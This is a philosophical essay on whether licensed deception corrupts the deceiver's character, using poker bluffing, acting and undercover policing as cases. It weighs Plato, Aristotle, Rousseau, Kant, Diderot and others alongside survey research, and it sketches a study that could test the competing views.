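# Whether practising licensed deception corrupts character

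## What licensed deception is and what it would mean for it to corrupt

Licensed deception is deception that the rules of a game, an art or an office permit. Poker players do it when they bluff, undercover police officers when they give a false name, and children when they play hiding games. People have long worried that it damages those who do it. Montaigne wrote in 1588 that the public welfare requires some men to betray and lie, and that those who accept the work sacrifice their honour and their conscience. In *Ethics for Adversaries*, the political philosopher Applbaum (2000) starts from that passage. Whether Montaigne was right depends partly on a factual question, which is whether people who deceive with permission become more dishonest where they have no permission.

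A poker player, an actor and an undercover London police officer all have permission to pretend, but they have rather little else in common. The poker player bets all his chips on a worthless hand, and his opponent folds a better one. The actor, playing Iago, tells Othello that his wife is unfaithful. The police officer, Carlo Soracchi, posed as "Carlo Neri" among socialist and antifascist groups from 2000 to 2005. For two of those years he lived with a woman, Donna McLean, who did not know he was a police officer. She gave evidence about it to a public inquiry in February 2026, according to the activist group Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance (2026).

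### Who is deceived, and who gave permission

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving someone as intentionally causing them to hold a belief that one knows or believes to be false. Deception therefore has to succeed, but it doesn't require words. A person can deceive by placing a bet, or by wearing a wedding ring when unmarried. To lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. Because a lie doesn't have to be believed, a person can lie without deceiving anyone.

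Actors hardly count as licensed deceivers on these definitions. Iago's lines are false, but the actor does not intend the audience to believe them, and the man playing Othello knows they are scripted. A performance becomes a lie only in odd cases, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of an actor who delivers a line about his life being too short so that the audience will think he is really dying. Ordinary actors rehearse a deceiver's steady gaze and plausible tone without intending to deceive. If acting did make people dishonest, the explanation could not be a habit of deceiving audiences.

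The poker player deceives, but whether he also lies is disputed. The psychologist Ekman, in *Lying and Deception*, holds that a bluff is not a lie, because the rules of poker notify everyone at the table that deception will occur. The philosopher Thomas Carson reaches a similar conclusion about negotiation. He argues that a false statement is a lie only if the speaker in some way guarantees its truth, and that two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their limits, each knowing that the other does so, give no such guarantee. For a worry about character, though, it matters little whether a bluff counts as a lie, because the opponent who folded the winning hand still holds a false belief that the bluffer meant him to hold.

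The bluffer has a *consented licence*, one that the deceived party has accepted. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Honour Among Thieves* compares it to the agreement between boxers, who may hit each other during a round but not before the bout or between rounds. This consent can fail. In a case from the same article, a rich amateur announces that he will drink and play until the money runs out. The argument is that once he is too drunk to judge whether to go on, he no longer consents and the others should not play him. The licence also does not easily extend beyond the game. *The Moral Poker Face* objects to a defence of everyday bluffing on the ground that people in everyday life, unlike poker players, do not know that bluffing is part of the game.

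Applbaum is surely right that even if all voters expect politicians to mislead them, they have not thereby consented to it. People who live in a bad neighbourhood likewise expect burglary without consenting to it.

The undercover officer has an *authorised licence*, which a third party gives without the target's agreement. *Being watched* (Loftus, 2024) describes undercover policing as inherently deceptive face-to-face work, sometimes over long periods, in which officers keep their identity secret. Under Britain's *Covert Human Intelligence Sources revised code of practice* (Home Office, 2022), a relationship has a covert purpose only if it is conducted in a way meant to keep one party unaware of that purpose. An authorising officer gives permission, and must believe that the deployment is necessary on a ground listed in statute and proportionate to its aim. A deployment is not justified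 if the police could reasonably get the information by less intrusive means. The officer or informant in the field must be clear about what the authorisation covers, and needs a separate authorisation for any crime they expect to commit.

The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius recognised both kinds of permission. He counted a falsehood as a lie, strictly speaking, only if it violated the hearer's right to judge freely. The hearer could give up that right by express or tacit consent, or someone with absolute authority over the hearer's rights could set it aside for reasons including the public good.

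Some philosophers have tried to justify undercover work by appealing to consent. In a book on the ethics of undercover policing, Christopher Nathan rejects that approach and argues that criminals make themselves liable to deception, much as an attacker makes himself liable to force. *Review of "The Ethics of Undercover Policing"* tests the idea on an imaginary gang leader, Derek, and an officer who gets close to him partly by manipulating Derek's mother, who thinks the family business is legitimate. On Nathan's view, Derek has no complaint, but his mother does, and deceiving her is at best a lesser evil. The reviewer doubts that the threat of harm is what justifies the deception and would rather appeal to what criminals deserve, but neither account depends on anyone having agreed to be deceived. The officer therefore deceives people who trust him in the ordinary way, some of whom have done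 nothing wrong, and this is much closer to unlicensed lying than bluffing at cards is.

A deception is licensed, in this sense, if some set of rules permits it, but the permission alone does not justify it. Applbaum argues that institutions cannot ordinarily "mint moral permissions" to do what would otherwise be wrong, and that a role's rules are whatever they happen to be, good or bad; there may be roles that a person can perform well only by being bad.

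### What would count as corruption

Applbaum imagines two countries. In Badland, everyone manipulates everyone else for personal gain. In Roland, the same manipulations take place, but each person carries them out as a faithful trustee for somebody else, and the people pride themselves on their virtue. To decide whether they are better people than their neighbours or have only found a better description of themselves, we need an account of character that does not assume the answer.

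Character consists of a person's lasting dispositions to act, feel and choose in certain ways. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* sets out the standard account, which gives these traits two features that bear on licensed deception. Traits are stable. They can change, but this usually takes time and effort, and a single lie does not make an honest person dishonest. Traits are also robust, so they show across many kinds of situation. Someone who tells friends the truth but consistently lies to parents and teachers is not honest. In an interview in Orbiter's *The Neglected Virtue*, the philosopher Christian Miller asks for the same consistency in the courtroom, at the bar, in the office and at home.

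In another interview, Miller's Book Review's *Can We Be Honest?* (2026), Miller describes acting honestly as not intentionally distorting the facts as one takes them to be. A bluffer seems to distort them regularly. If that alone made him a dishonest person, the definition would settle the question, and we would learn nothing about whether bluffing had changed him. It is therefore sensible to set the licensed acts aside and look at how he behaves where no licence applies. Miller also thinks that virtue requires good motives as well as good conduct, so someone who stays truthful purely out of fear of exposure would fall short of full honesty. This means a person's motives can worsen while his behaviour stays the same, and researchers would find that hard to detect.

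A second distinction is between skill at deceiving and willingness to deceive when it is wrong. A poker player who learns to keep his hands still has gained skill, but the game would have corrupted him only if it had made him more willing to deceive when it is wrong.

Questionnaire studies suggest that the ability to lie and the willingness to lie are separate. In *The structure of deception*, Makowski, Pham and colleagues (2021) analysed how 716 people in Singapore responded to statements such as "I find lying difficult" and "I lie more often than most people do". The answers fell into four dimensions: how often people lie, how able they think they are, how bad lying feels or seems to them, and how far their readiness to lie depends on the circumstances. Ability is one of these dimensions, and willingness is spread over the other three. Palena (2022) gave an Italian version to 316 people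 and found that the structure held up well.

Skill at deceiving and willingness to deceive may be related even though they are separate. *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars* (2019) surveyed 194 laypeople and found that those who rated themselves better at deceiving also reported telling more lies per day, and more lies to colleagues and friends. Skill may breed willingness, but it could equally be that sociable people meet more occasions to lie, which makes them both lie more often and feel more confident in lying, an explanation that Makowski and colleagues take from earlier research. They also point out that agreeable and conscientious people may describe themselves as poor liars because they seldom try. All of these findings rest on people's ratings of themselves, which don't measure how well they deceive.

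Discussions of the subject often run together three further things: excess within the role, spillover and psychological harm.

*Excess within the role* is deceiving, during the role, in ways that the licence does not cover. The poker story in The Philosophers' Magazine is a neat example. A player known as The-G bets everything on almost nothing, and his opponent, Mountain Mike, who holds four deuces, calls. Without showing his cards The-G announces four aces. Mike throws his hand away in disgust and so loses a pot he had won. The bet was a legitimate bluff. The announcement was not, because players take the time for deception to be over once somebody has called the final bet. (The casino's official rule puts the end of the hand slightly later, when the cards are face up, so even at a card table people can disagree about where the licence stops.)

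The police case is more serious. According to The Week's *A public inquiry is laying bare decades' worth of dubious tactics*, police guidelines now describe sexual relationships while undercover as "never acceptable". By that standard, Soracchi went too far within his role when he had a relationship with McLean. Such relationships were a large part of why Theresa May, then Home Secretary, announced a public inquiry in March 2015. The Undercover Policing Inquiry's *Formation of the Special Operations Squad* (2023) traces the decision to revelations by journalists and activists, including women whom officers had deceived in this way.

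*Spillover* is deceiving outside the role because of practice inside it. For example, the officer returns to a desk job and starts to falsify his expenses, or the card player lies to his sister about a loan, and neither would have done so without the years of practice. *Psychological harm* is harm to the deceiver's own mind, such as anxiety or confusion about who one is. Either can occur without the other, so a former officer may suffer badly and still be truthful.

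Only spillover is direct evidence that honesty has decayed. Excess within the role is weaker evidence, and harm is weaker still. An officer may overstep because the limits were vague, because nobody was supervising him, or because the role gave him an opportunity he would never otherwise have had.

Spillover is hard to identify when a role has no clear limits. A poker hand and a play have definite ends, but an officer who lives under a false name may have to mislead his own family about where he has been, and the secrecy of the job plausibly covers that. The Home Office recognises that keeping up a cover can require conduct that nobody foresaw when granting the authorisation. A fair test of spillover would therefore have to count only lies that serve no purpose in the job.

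### Three views and a study that could decide between them

There are three main views about how practising deception affects character. The first is that it forms character through habituation, in which repeated acts build the disposition they express, so people who deceive repeatedly become disposed to deceive. The second is that people can keep their roles apart, so the standards they follow at the table, on stage or in an operation do not govern what they do elsewhere. The third is that the practice itself has little effect, and any dishonesty we see in people who do deceptive work arises because certain kinds of people enter and stay in it, or because the setting rewards lying.

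To tell these apart, a study would need to measure people's honesty before they enter the role and again afterwards, include a comparison group, and test honesty outside the role. If any of these were missing, the result would be ambiguous.

Suppose that 20% of undercover recruits cheat on some private task before their first deployment and 35% do so five years later, while the rate among detectives doing ordinary investigative work over the same years rises from 20% to 33%. The estimated effect of undercover work is the difference between the two changes, (35 − 20) − (33 − 20), or 2 percentage points rather than 15. Without the first measurement, a researcher could not tell whether the two groups had started with the same rate of cheating.

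The test should measure behaviour, for example by giving people a chance to cheat for money when nobody seems to be watching. Self-report has some value. Makowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's reports of how often they lie matched their cheating on a laboratory task, and they took care to define lying neutrally and to measure how much respondents wanted to look good. But self-report is especially risky to rely on with people whose trade is managing impressions. They might conceal more than others do or, being used to talking about deception, admit more. The researchers would also want to measure skill separately, test in several settings, and wait before testing. If character changes slowly, a test an hour after a game may detect only a mood.

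The three views predict different results. If practice forms character, a gap in honesty should open between the deceivers and the comparison group after entry, and grow with the amount of deceiving people have done. If people can keep roles apart, the deceivers should become more skilled while their honesty elsewhere changes no more than the comparison group's. If less honest people are more likely to enter, the gap should be there on the first day and not widen. If more honest people are more likely to leave, the gap should widen only if the researchers lose track of those who leave. If circumstances are responsible, the gap should close once people move to a setting where lying brings no advantage.

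How close anyone can get to this depends on the group. A researcher can randomly choose which children learn a hiding game this week, but not who spends five years under a false name. For police officers, the obvious comparison is with people who applied for undercover work and were turned down, but the selectors may have rejected them for the very trait at issue.

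## The case that practised deceit becomes character

The view that people become deceivers by practising deception is much older than any systematic evidence about it. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates designs an education for the guardians, the soldiers and future rulers of an ideal city, and asks whether they should be good at imitation. He means speaking as though one were somebody else. Homer imitates, rather than narrates, when he delivers an old priest's plea for his daughter's release as if he were the priest.

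### Plato on mimics, audiences and rulers who lie

Socrates' main worry about imitation is habit, though he also thinks that nobody does many things well. He says the guardians should not be clever at imitating anything shameful, "lest from the imitation they imbibe the reality", because imitations that continue from youth far into life become second nature in body, speech and thought. Owl Eyes' *Introduction and Analysis* expresses the same worry about the actor, whose mask "is apt to become his face". Socrates therefore forbids the guardians to play cowards, drunkards or madmen, or women and slaves, whom Plato considered inferior. They should know what bad people are like without ever acting like them. If a mimic who could turn himself into anything came to the city, the citizens would pour myrrh over his head and send him somewhere else.

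Plato's claim is about long practice that starts early, and he allows exceptions. A good man may imitate an inferior who is for once doing something good, and he may imitate baser people in jest. The claim is also about imitation, which isn't the same as deception. An actor who plays Iago for a season deceives nobody, but on Plato's account he is at risk because he spends every evening talking like a villain. A poker player may deceive people all night, but at most he imitates someone with a good hand, who is no worse a person than he is.

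A passage about audiences in Book X of the *Republic* is more worrying for poker players. Plato says that even the best of us enjoy watching a hero wail and beat his breast, though we would be ashamed to do the same. The theatre satisfies the part of the soul that wants to weep, which we normally restrain. The better part relaxes its guard because the troubles are somebody else's and pitying him seems no cause for shame. Later, when the troubles are our own, the feeling we have indulged is harder to control. Comedy works the same way. A man who laughs at buffoonery he would be ashamed to perform becomes a comedian in private before he notices.

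This is a good argument because it explains how permission could make people more vulnerable rather than protect them. On Plato's account, knowing that it is only a play lets the feeling grow, because people don't guard against something they think is harmless. Applied to cards, the argument would be that a man who would never let himself enjoy fooling a friend does let himself enjoy it at the table, and then keeps the taste for it when he leaves. Plato's only evidence is the agreement of Socrates' listeners, which is weak support because they agree with most of what Socrates says.

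The purpose of the pretence also seems to matter to Plato. In a commentary on LibreTexts, McAleer reads the ban in Book X as covering poetry that aims at pleasure, which leaves room for imitation that aims at moral improvement. A few pages before the argument about mimics, Plato also allows the rulers, and nobody else, to lie to enemies or citizens for the benefit of the city. He reasons that falsehood is useless to gods but useful to human beings as a kind of medicine, and that only physicians should handle medicine. He thinks a private citizen who lies to the rulers does something worse than a patient who misleads his doctor.

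The rulers are thus licensed to lie, in effect by themselves. Plato does not ask how lying affects them, and his comparison with medicine rather obscures the question, because a drug acts on the patient, not the doctor. He could reply that rulers lie only rarely and in measured doses, or that their characters are already set by the time they rule. Both replies would fit his emphasis on youth and long repetition. But the first would not apply to an undercover officer who lies every day for five years.

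### How acts form character

Plato says that imitation settles into nature but says little about how, and Aristotle gives a fuller account in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He argues that virtues of character do not come by nature. A stone cannot learn to rise, even if somebody throws it upwards ten thousand times, whereas people have a natural capacity to become either just or unjust, and their actions decide which. They become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building. Practice can also make them worse, since playing the lyre produces bad lyre-players as well as good ones. Aristotle concludes that "states of character arise out of like activities" and that the habits people form in youth make all the difference.

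The process then reinforces itself. Exercise makes people strong, and strong people can exercise more. In the same way, abstaining from pleasures makes people temperate, and temperate people are the most able to abstain. Feelings change too. Aristotle treats the pleasure or pain that comes with an act as a sign of character, so a man who abstains but resents it is not yet temperate. Lying could plausibly develop in the same way. The first lies are unpleasant to tell, but repetition makes them less so. This removes one restraint, so the person lies more and may eventually come to like it.

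Aristotle's account of truthfulness is mainly about what people claim about themselves. He leaves out the keeping of agreements, which he assigns to justice. The truthful man tells the truth even when nothing is at stake, because that is his character, and so he can be relied on even more when something is. An undercover officer has to lie about where he grew up and what he did at the weekend, even though nothing is at stake in most of these remarks individually. If truthfulness is a habit that people maintain in small matters, he has stopped maintaining it.

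Jokes and games do not get a general exemption either. Plato allowed the good man to imitate baser people in jest. Aristotle thought amusement was a necessary part of life, but he also thought that people's jokes are movements of their character and that a well-bred man will not make certain jokes. A person who behaves badly in fun may therefore be revealing something about himself.

### Whether a bluff is the right kind of act

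Aristotle describes boasting as claiming to have more than one has, and a bluff is almost literally that. A defender of poker could reply that the bluffer does not choose his act as a lie, and that only acts chosen as lies could make him a liar. Aristotle offers some support for this reply. He holds that to act justly, and not merely do what a just person would do, someone must know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchangeable character. The bluffer knowingly chooses to bluff, but he does it to win the pot and would be just as happy to win it with four aces, so he doesn't choose deception for its own sake.

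This defence doesn't work. Aristotle's conditions describe how a person acts who already has the virtue. He introduces them to answer the objection that people who become just by doing just acts would seem to be just already. His answer is that learners do just acts before they do them as just people do. An act can therefore help to form character without meeting the conditions. Otherwise nobody could start to acquire a virtue. The defence would also clear too many people, such as embezzlers, who don't deceive for the sake of deceiving either. Aristotle distinguishes the man who enjoys the lie itself from the man who lies for reputation or gain, but he counts both as liars.

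Whether bluffing is practice for fraud depends on what makes two activities "like" each other. In both, one person wants another to believe something false, watches his face to see whether it is working, and profits if it does. If those similarities are what count, poker is practice for fraud. But the bluffer's opponent has agreed to the game and would do the same to him. Aristotle says that purpose, not capacity, makes the boaster, which suggests that character depends mainly on purpose. If so, the bluffer is practising competition within rules, and that need not make him a cheat.

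It does not help much to ask what a virtuous person would do. *Virtual virtues, virtual vices* (2013), a chapter in *Ethics in the Virtual World*, considers using that question to decide what video games may contain, and finds that the test works only if we already know that a virtuous person would not do the thing. Anyone who condemns bluffing on the ground that honest people don't bluff has the same problem.

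The defence from purpose is weaker for undercover officers. An officer may have an excellent purpose, such as preventing a murder, but his targets have not agreed to be deceived, as players in a game have. Day after day, he wins people's trust in order to use it.

If like activities form character, honest activities count too. A card player may bluff thirty times in an evening and then tell his wife truthfully how much he lost, and nothing in Aristotle suggests that only the bluffs shape his character. An officer who lives under a false name for months has far fewer chances to practise honesty. The habituation argument is therefore much stronger for long infiltration than for a weekly card game, even before we consider whether the two kinds of deception are morally alike.

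### The case against actors

Critics of the theatre made the most use of these ideas. Tertullian, a Christian who wrote in Carthage around the year 200, told his fellow believers to stay away from all public shows. His main complaint was idolatry, and Storin (2025), in *Tertullian of Carthage, On the Shows*, describes him as trying to convince readers that the races, plays and gladiatorial contests are all hopelessly tied to it. But in the treatise, which New Advent publishes in English, Tertullian also attacks pretence. He argues that God is the author of truth and hates whatever is false, and so will never approve of anyone who puts on a false voice, sex or age, or who feigns love, anger or tears.

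Tertullian also rejects the idea of a licence. He holds that what is wrong anywhere is wrong everywhere, including on stage. If he is right, the actor does wrong simply by acting, whether or not acting also makes him lie to his friends. This part of Tertullian's case is therefore no argument that acting corrupts character, though people have often taken the two claims together.

Some of Tertullian's examples are even evidence against corruption. A father who guards his daughter's ears from every foul word takes her to the theatre, where she hears plenty of them. A man who shrinks from the corpse of someone who died naturally sits calmly in the amphitheatre and looks at mangled bodies. Tertullian accuses these people of inconsistency. But if he describes them accurately, they keep their standards for shows fairly separate from their standards for the rest of life, since the father still guards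 his daughter elsewhere and the man still can't look at a corpse in the street.

Augustine, who had loved the theatre as a student in Carthage, was more careful about whether actors deceive. In the *Confessions* he worries, much as Plato did, about spectators who enjoy feeling sorrow for people they cannot help. But in the *Soliloquies* he distinguishes falsehoods meant to deceive from those meant to please, and puts comedies and mimes in the second group. He adds that the Roman actor Roscius could be a true actor only by being a false Hecuba. English Puritan writers dropped the distinction. Stephen Gosson, a former playwright, argued in *Plays Confuted in Five Actions* (1582) that a commoner who takes on the bearing of a prince uses outward signs to present himself as what he is not, which counts as lying. William Prynne's *Histrio-mastix* (1633) treats acting as a form of hypocrisy, and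 the English word "hypocrite" does come from the Greek for an actor.

Jonas Barish, who wrote the standard history of hostility to the theatre, *The Antitheatrical Prejudice* (1981), was not persuaded by it. The reasons people gave for disliking the theatre changed from century to century while the dislike remained. He connects Prynne's version with a belief that God gave each creature one fixed nature, which it should not try to exceed. Anyone who believes that will be disturbed by a man who can play a king one day and a murderer the next, however honest he is offstage. The age of the tradition adds little to its weight as evidence, because most of its writers had not observed that actors lied more than other people.

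Rousseau tried to argue from facts. The mathematician d'Alembert had suggested that Geneva should have a theatre and keep its actors respectable by law. Rousseau replied in an open letter of 1758, *A Mr. D'Alembert*, that actors everywhere lead disorderly lives, run up debts and have few scruples about how they pay for their pleasures. He says that people everywhere despise them, most of all where morals are purest. He argues that a universal prejudice must have a universal cause, which can only be the profession itself. Priests cannot have started it, because Roman law declared actors infamous before Christianity existed. D'Alembert thought that actors became contemptible because people held them in contempt, but Rousseau asks why people would have started to despise them.

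Actors' bad reputation has many possible explanations, one of which is that the job was poor, insecure and itinerant. Sabine Chaouche writes in The French Mag that French society before the Revolution kept actors out of respectable company even when they lived model lives, and took fame on the stage as the best proof that someone was a liar at heart. A reputation formed this way is no evidence of how actors behave.

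The exception Rousseau makes for Greece damages his case even more. Actors there, he admits, held public offices and served on embassies. He gives several reasons, among them that tragedy had a sacred origin, that only men performed, and that the actors did not depend on ticket sales for a living. These conditions gave them a pride and a disinterestedness that sometimes seemed to raise the actor to the level of his part. But Greek actors pretended just as much as French ones, so if pretending ennobled people in Athens and degraded them in Paris, the money and the company they kept must explain the difference.

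Rousseau's stronger argument concerns skill. In the passage that The French Mag quotes, he describes the actor's talent as the art of counterfeiting himself and of saying what he does not think as naturally as if he thought it. Rousseau thinks that this breeds baseness and falseness. He concedes elsewhere in the letter that an actor is not exactly a deceiver, since the audience knows what the actor is doing. But he objects that the actor cultivates a talent for deceiving as his whole trade, and acquires habits that are innocent only on the stage. He doubts that a man who has learned to sound passionately in love will never use that skill to seduce a girl. The temptation to deceive grows as deceiving becomes easier, so actors would have to be better than other people to behave as well as other people do.

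Rousseau's mechanism differs from Aristotle's and is easier to believe, because it does not require acting to change what the actor wants or thinks permissible. The actor has the same temptations as everybody else and a better chance of getting away with deceit. The survey finding that self-rated good liars report telling more lies is at least consistent with this. If Rousseau is right, skill at deceiving would remain separate from willingness to deceive, but would regularly create opportunities to act on it.

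Rousseau also wrote his own adaptation of Plato's attack on the poets, *De l'imitation théâtrale*. At the end, he invites the friends of poetry to prove, if they can, that people may give themselves up to its pleasures without risk. This seems a bit unfair, since it puts the burden of proof on poetry's defenders when its critics had produced so little evidence in two thousand years.

### Playing at virtue and playing at vice

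In his *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798), Immanuel Kant takes a kinder view of pretence. He remarks that the more civilised people are, the more they are actors. They put on affection, modesty and respect for each other, but they deceive nobody, because everyone understands that the show is not entirely sincere. He thinks this is good because people who play at virtues for long enough gradually come to have them.

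If pretended kindness can turn into kindness, one would expect pretended villainy to turn into villainy. Plato accepted both. He wanted the guardians to imitate brave and sober men from childhood for the same reason that he forbade them to imitate cowards. But the two cases are not quite parallel. Someone who pretends to be considerate still does considerate things, such as listening to dull stories and remembering birthdays, whatever he feels at the time, and other people thank him for it. An actor who plays Iago does not practise ruining anyone, and if he tried Iago's methods on the rest of the cast, they would shun him.

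This difference protects actors more than other people who are licensed to deceive. A poker player actually gives his opponents false beliefs, and wins their money by doing so. Undercover work involves real betrayal, and an officer's superiors may commend him for it.

Kant's claim also raises a difficulty for anyone who says that infiltrators become what they practise. An infiltrator spends much of his time pretending to have good qualities, for example as a loyal comrade who comes to every meeting or as an attentive partner. If Kant is right that playing at virtue awakens it, several years of this should leave him more attached to the people he is deceiving. It might also make him a readier liar. The general principle that practice forms character isn't enough to predict the effect, because it doesn't specify whether he has been practising friendship or betrayal.

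### Professions that reward deceit

Sissela Bok's *Lying* (1978), a study of deception in public and private life, extends the argument from the deceiver's own habits to the people around him. Her account of the individual liar is close to Aristotle's: after the first lies others come more easily, the barriers against lying wear down, and the liar gets worse at telling which lies matter. But she also thinks that lying spreads from person to person. People copy the lies they see succeed, lie to get even, or lie first because they expect others to. In professions, a practice that began with a few hard cases can become routine, especially where those who deceive see the benefits firsthand and never hear from the people it harms.

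One of her examples is the inflated letter of recommendation. Once most referees exaggerate, readers discount what they read, and an honest referee who calls a good student "good" harms the student. So he exaggerates too. Deception has spread through the whole profession, yet the referee may be as scrupulous as ever about everything else, and he would presumably stop exaggerating if the others did.

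Bok's two mechanisms need separate tests. If lying corrupts the liar's character, we would expect him to carry the habit into his next job. If a profession's standards have slipped, we would expect its members to deceive more at work, perhaps well beyond what their licence covers, but to behave normally elsewhere.

A more recent argument starts from traits instead of acts. Sabrina Little, a competitive distance runner, argues in *Performance-enhancing vices* that some defects of character help people win. Envy makes an athlete hate losing and therefore train harder. Pride hurts a runner who overestimates her speed, because she will set off too fast and collapse, but it helps a runner who thinks she matters more than her rivals, because she will suffer a great deal to defend her reputation. Intransigence, a refusal to stop when one should, helps people finish more races. Little counts a trait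 as such a vice if it helps in competition but also makes someone a worse friend or citizen. She thinks that sport both selects for these traits and reinforces them, and that athletes also bring them to their lives as neighbours and parents.

The argument extends easily to deceptive work. A role that pays people to win trust and exploit it might reward coldness towards those who trust them, and people can't easily stop being cold when they leave work. This is perhaps the most worrying version of the habituation argument, because the trait can carry over even if bluffing and lying are different kinds of act.

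But Little's evidence is some famous rivalries and her own experience, which is mixed. She returned to racing in 2021 after nearly two years away, during which she had her first child. She no longer cared desperately about winning, and when she fell off the pace in a national championship, she felt happy for the women ahead of her. She was a slower runner, but she thought the change was good for the rest of her life. The selfishness she had needed as an athlete faded once her circumstances changed, which one would not expect of a settled vice. And if sport selects for envious people as well as making people envious, we cannot tell how much envy sport produces just by observing that many athletes are envious.

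### What the argument needs

Practising licensed deception can corrupt character only if four conditions hold. Repeating an act must create a lasting disposition. That disposition must extend beyond licensed cases, so that someone who has practised deceiving with permission becomes readier to deceive without it. The change must be in willingness to deceive, or in skill that brings willingness with it, as Rousseau thought. And the practice must be heavy enough to outweigh all the honest dealing in the rest of the person's life.

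A before-and-after study with a comparison group could test each of these. Because Plato and Aristotle emphasised youth, it could also compare people who started young with people who started late. The breadth of the disposition is the hardest to establish and matters most. Whether practice at bluffing makes people readier to lie is a question about behaviour, even if philosophers can argue about whether a bluff is the same kind of act as a lie. No experiment could refute Tertullian's rejection of all licences, because his objection would stand even if every actor were truthful offstage.

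The versions of the argument also imply that different people are at risk. If Aristotle's principle depends on what people do to each other, practice should corrupt long-term infiltrators most, poker players less, and actors hardly at all. Plato would expect actors to be corrupted, particularly those who began as children and play bad men. Researchers could test his version by randomly assigning young actors to play heroes or villains, then checking some years later which group cheated more. Neither group would have deceived anyone on stage, so any difference would have to come from imitation.

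## The case that a role can be kept apart from the person

People who believe in role separation would expect the actors who played villains to end up cheating no more than the actors who played heroes. They can accept that practice forms dispositions but deny that poker players and actors are practising dishonesty. In their view, deceiving someone in a game betrays nobody's trust, learning how to deceive doesn't make anyone want to, and a good performer keeps his distance from the part.

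### Deceiving without inviting trust

Thomas Carson holds that lying requires a guarantee of truth. If he is right, a liar invites other people to rely on his word and then betrays them, as *Grice's Desideratum of Conversational Candour*, a post on a mailing list, points out. A bluffer gives no such guarantee, and the other players have not trusted him. So even if people form their character by repeating similar actions, as Aristotle thought, bluffing does not form a liar's character, because the bluffer is not practising the betrayal of trust.

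Actors vouch for nothing either, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts their lines as statements.

In *Are Lawyers Liars?*, Applbaum (1998) doubts that a role can turn a lie into something else. He had earlier suggested that lawyers are serial liars, because they repeatedly try to make others believe things they believe to be false. Lawyers objected that he had misdescribed their work. Their defence draws on the idea, developed by the philosophers John Rawls and John Searle, that the rules of a practice create acts that could not exist without them. Castling exists only because of the rules of chess, and they argue that what a lawyer does in court is likewise advocacy and not lying. Applbaum answers that the misdescription lies in the practice of law. A player who castles also moves two pieces of wood, and an act can be called advocacy in law and still be a lie.

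Applbaum's best evidence comes from the American Bar Association's model rules, which forbid dishonesty but define it narrowly. A lawyer may misstate what settlement a client would accept, because by convention such remarks do not count as statements of material fact. Applbaum asks why, in that case, anyone bothers to make them.

Poker players have a stronger case than negotiators for keeping the role apart from the person. Suppose there is $100 in the pot and a player bets another $100. His opponent's hand can beat only a bluff. The opponent must pay $100 for a chance to win $200, so calling is profitable only if he thinks the probability of a bluff is more than one in three. If he folds, he has judged the probability to be lower from the size of the bet and how the player has played all evening, without taking the player's word for anything. A negotiator who says he cannot go above $200,000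 stakes nothing on the claim, and if it works, it is because the other side half believes him.

Applbaum makes an exception for art, amusement and play, but only where the false belief does not influence somebody's will. The exception covers a performance of *Othello* but not a bluff in poker, which is meant to make someone fold. A defender of poker therefore has to rely on the players' consent and not just on the fact that poker is a game. The people an undercover officer deceives have given no such consent, however his superiors describe the work.

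### Being able to deceive and being willing to

Plato's *Lesser Hippias* (also called the *Hippias Minor*) is about skill at deceiving. Hippias, a travelling teacher, tells Socrates that Homer made Achilles truthful and Odysseus false, and that the two kinds of man are opposites. Socrates gets him to agree that a false man must have the power to speak falsely, then tests the idea with arithmetic. An ignorant man who wants to give a false answer to 3 times 700 might say 2,100 by accident, but Hippias can get it wrong every time because he knows the answer. The same holds in geometry and astronomy. Socrates concludes that the person best able to lie about a subject is the one who knows the truth about it, so the truthful man and the false man are the same.

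Socrates then argues that a runner who runs slowly on purpose is better than one who can't go any faster, and that an archer who misses on purpose is better than one who misses by accident. If justice is also a kind of power or knowledge, then the man who does wrong on purpose, "if there be such a man", must be the good man. Hippias refuses to accept this, and Socrates admits that he can't either.

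In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle thinks the argument in Plato's dialogue wrongly assumes that anyone who can deceive is a false man. He also objects to its examples. A man who limps on purpose is better off than a lame man only because he is mimicking a limp; if he had really made himself lame on purpose, he would presumably be worse. Aristotle relies on the same distinction when he remarks that a man is a boaster because of his purpose, not his capacity. Stefou's *Does the Good Man Do Injustice Voluntarily?* finds a similar thought in the dialogue, reading the just man as refusing to do injustice because he does not want to.

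A poker player learns to keep his voice level and to bet consistently with the hand he is pretending to have, and to do that he has to know exactly how bad his own hand is. But he need not come to want to mislead his friends. Similarly, a locksmith opens other people's doors all day with much the same movements as a burglar, but we don't expect him to take up burglary, because he works for owners who have asked him to open them.

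The argument shows that having a skill doesn't always make someone willing to misuse it, but not that it never does. Rousseau's point about temptation still stands, since a locksmith who falls into debt has skills for burglary that most debtors lack. How many locksmiths use them that way is a factual question that the definition of a burglar can't settle.

### The actor who watches himself

In his dialogue *The Paradox of Acting*, Diderot argues that the best mimics absorb nothing of what they imitate, whereas Plato feared that mimics do absorb it. Diderot thinks a great actor feels none of the emotions he portrays and has in himself "an unmoved and disinterested onlooker".

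Diderot's main reason for thinking that great actors don't feel their parts is that they have to repeat them. Someone who really felt a part would be full of fire on the first night and worn out by the third, whereas great actors are consistent and tend to improve. By her sixth performance in a part, the tragic actress Mlle Clairon knew every detail of her acting by heart, as she knew the words. While playing a man beside himself with terror, the actor Le Kain noticed a diamond that had dropped from an actress's ear and pushed it towards the wings with his foot. After the performance, such an actor changes his clothes and goes to bed tired, but without the sadness the audience feels.

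If Diderot is right, Plato misunderstood how imitation works, at least in people who are good at it. A skilled actor playing a villain never comes to share the villain's feelings, because part of him stays detached and checks the effect of his performance.

Diderot also writes that the actor weeps like an unbelieving priest preaching on the Passion, or like a seducer at the feet of a woman he does not love. The detachment that protects an actor from his part therefore also makes a good hypocrite, which is close to what worried Rousseau.

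Diderot found actors polished, cold, vain and short of friends, but he denied that playing many characters had made them lose their own. He thought people who said so had confused cause and effect, and that actors can play every character because they have none to begin with. He also blamed their faults on poverty, poor education and the public's contempt for them.

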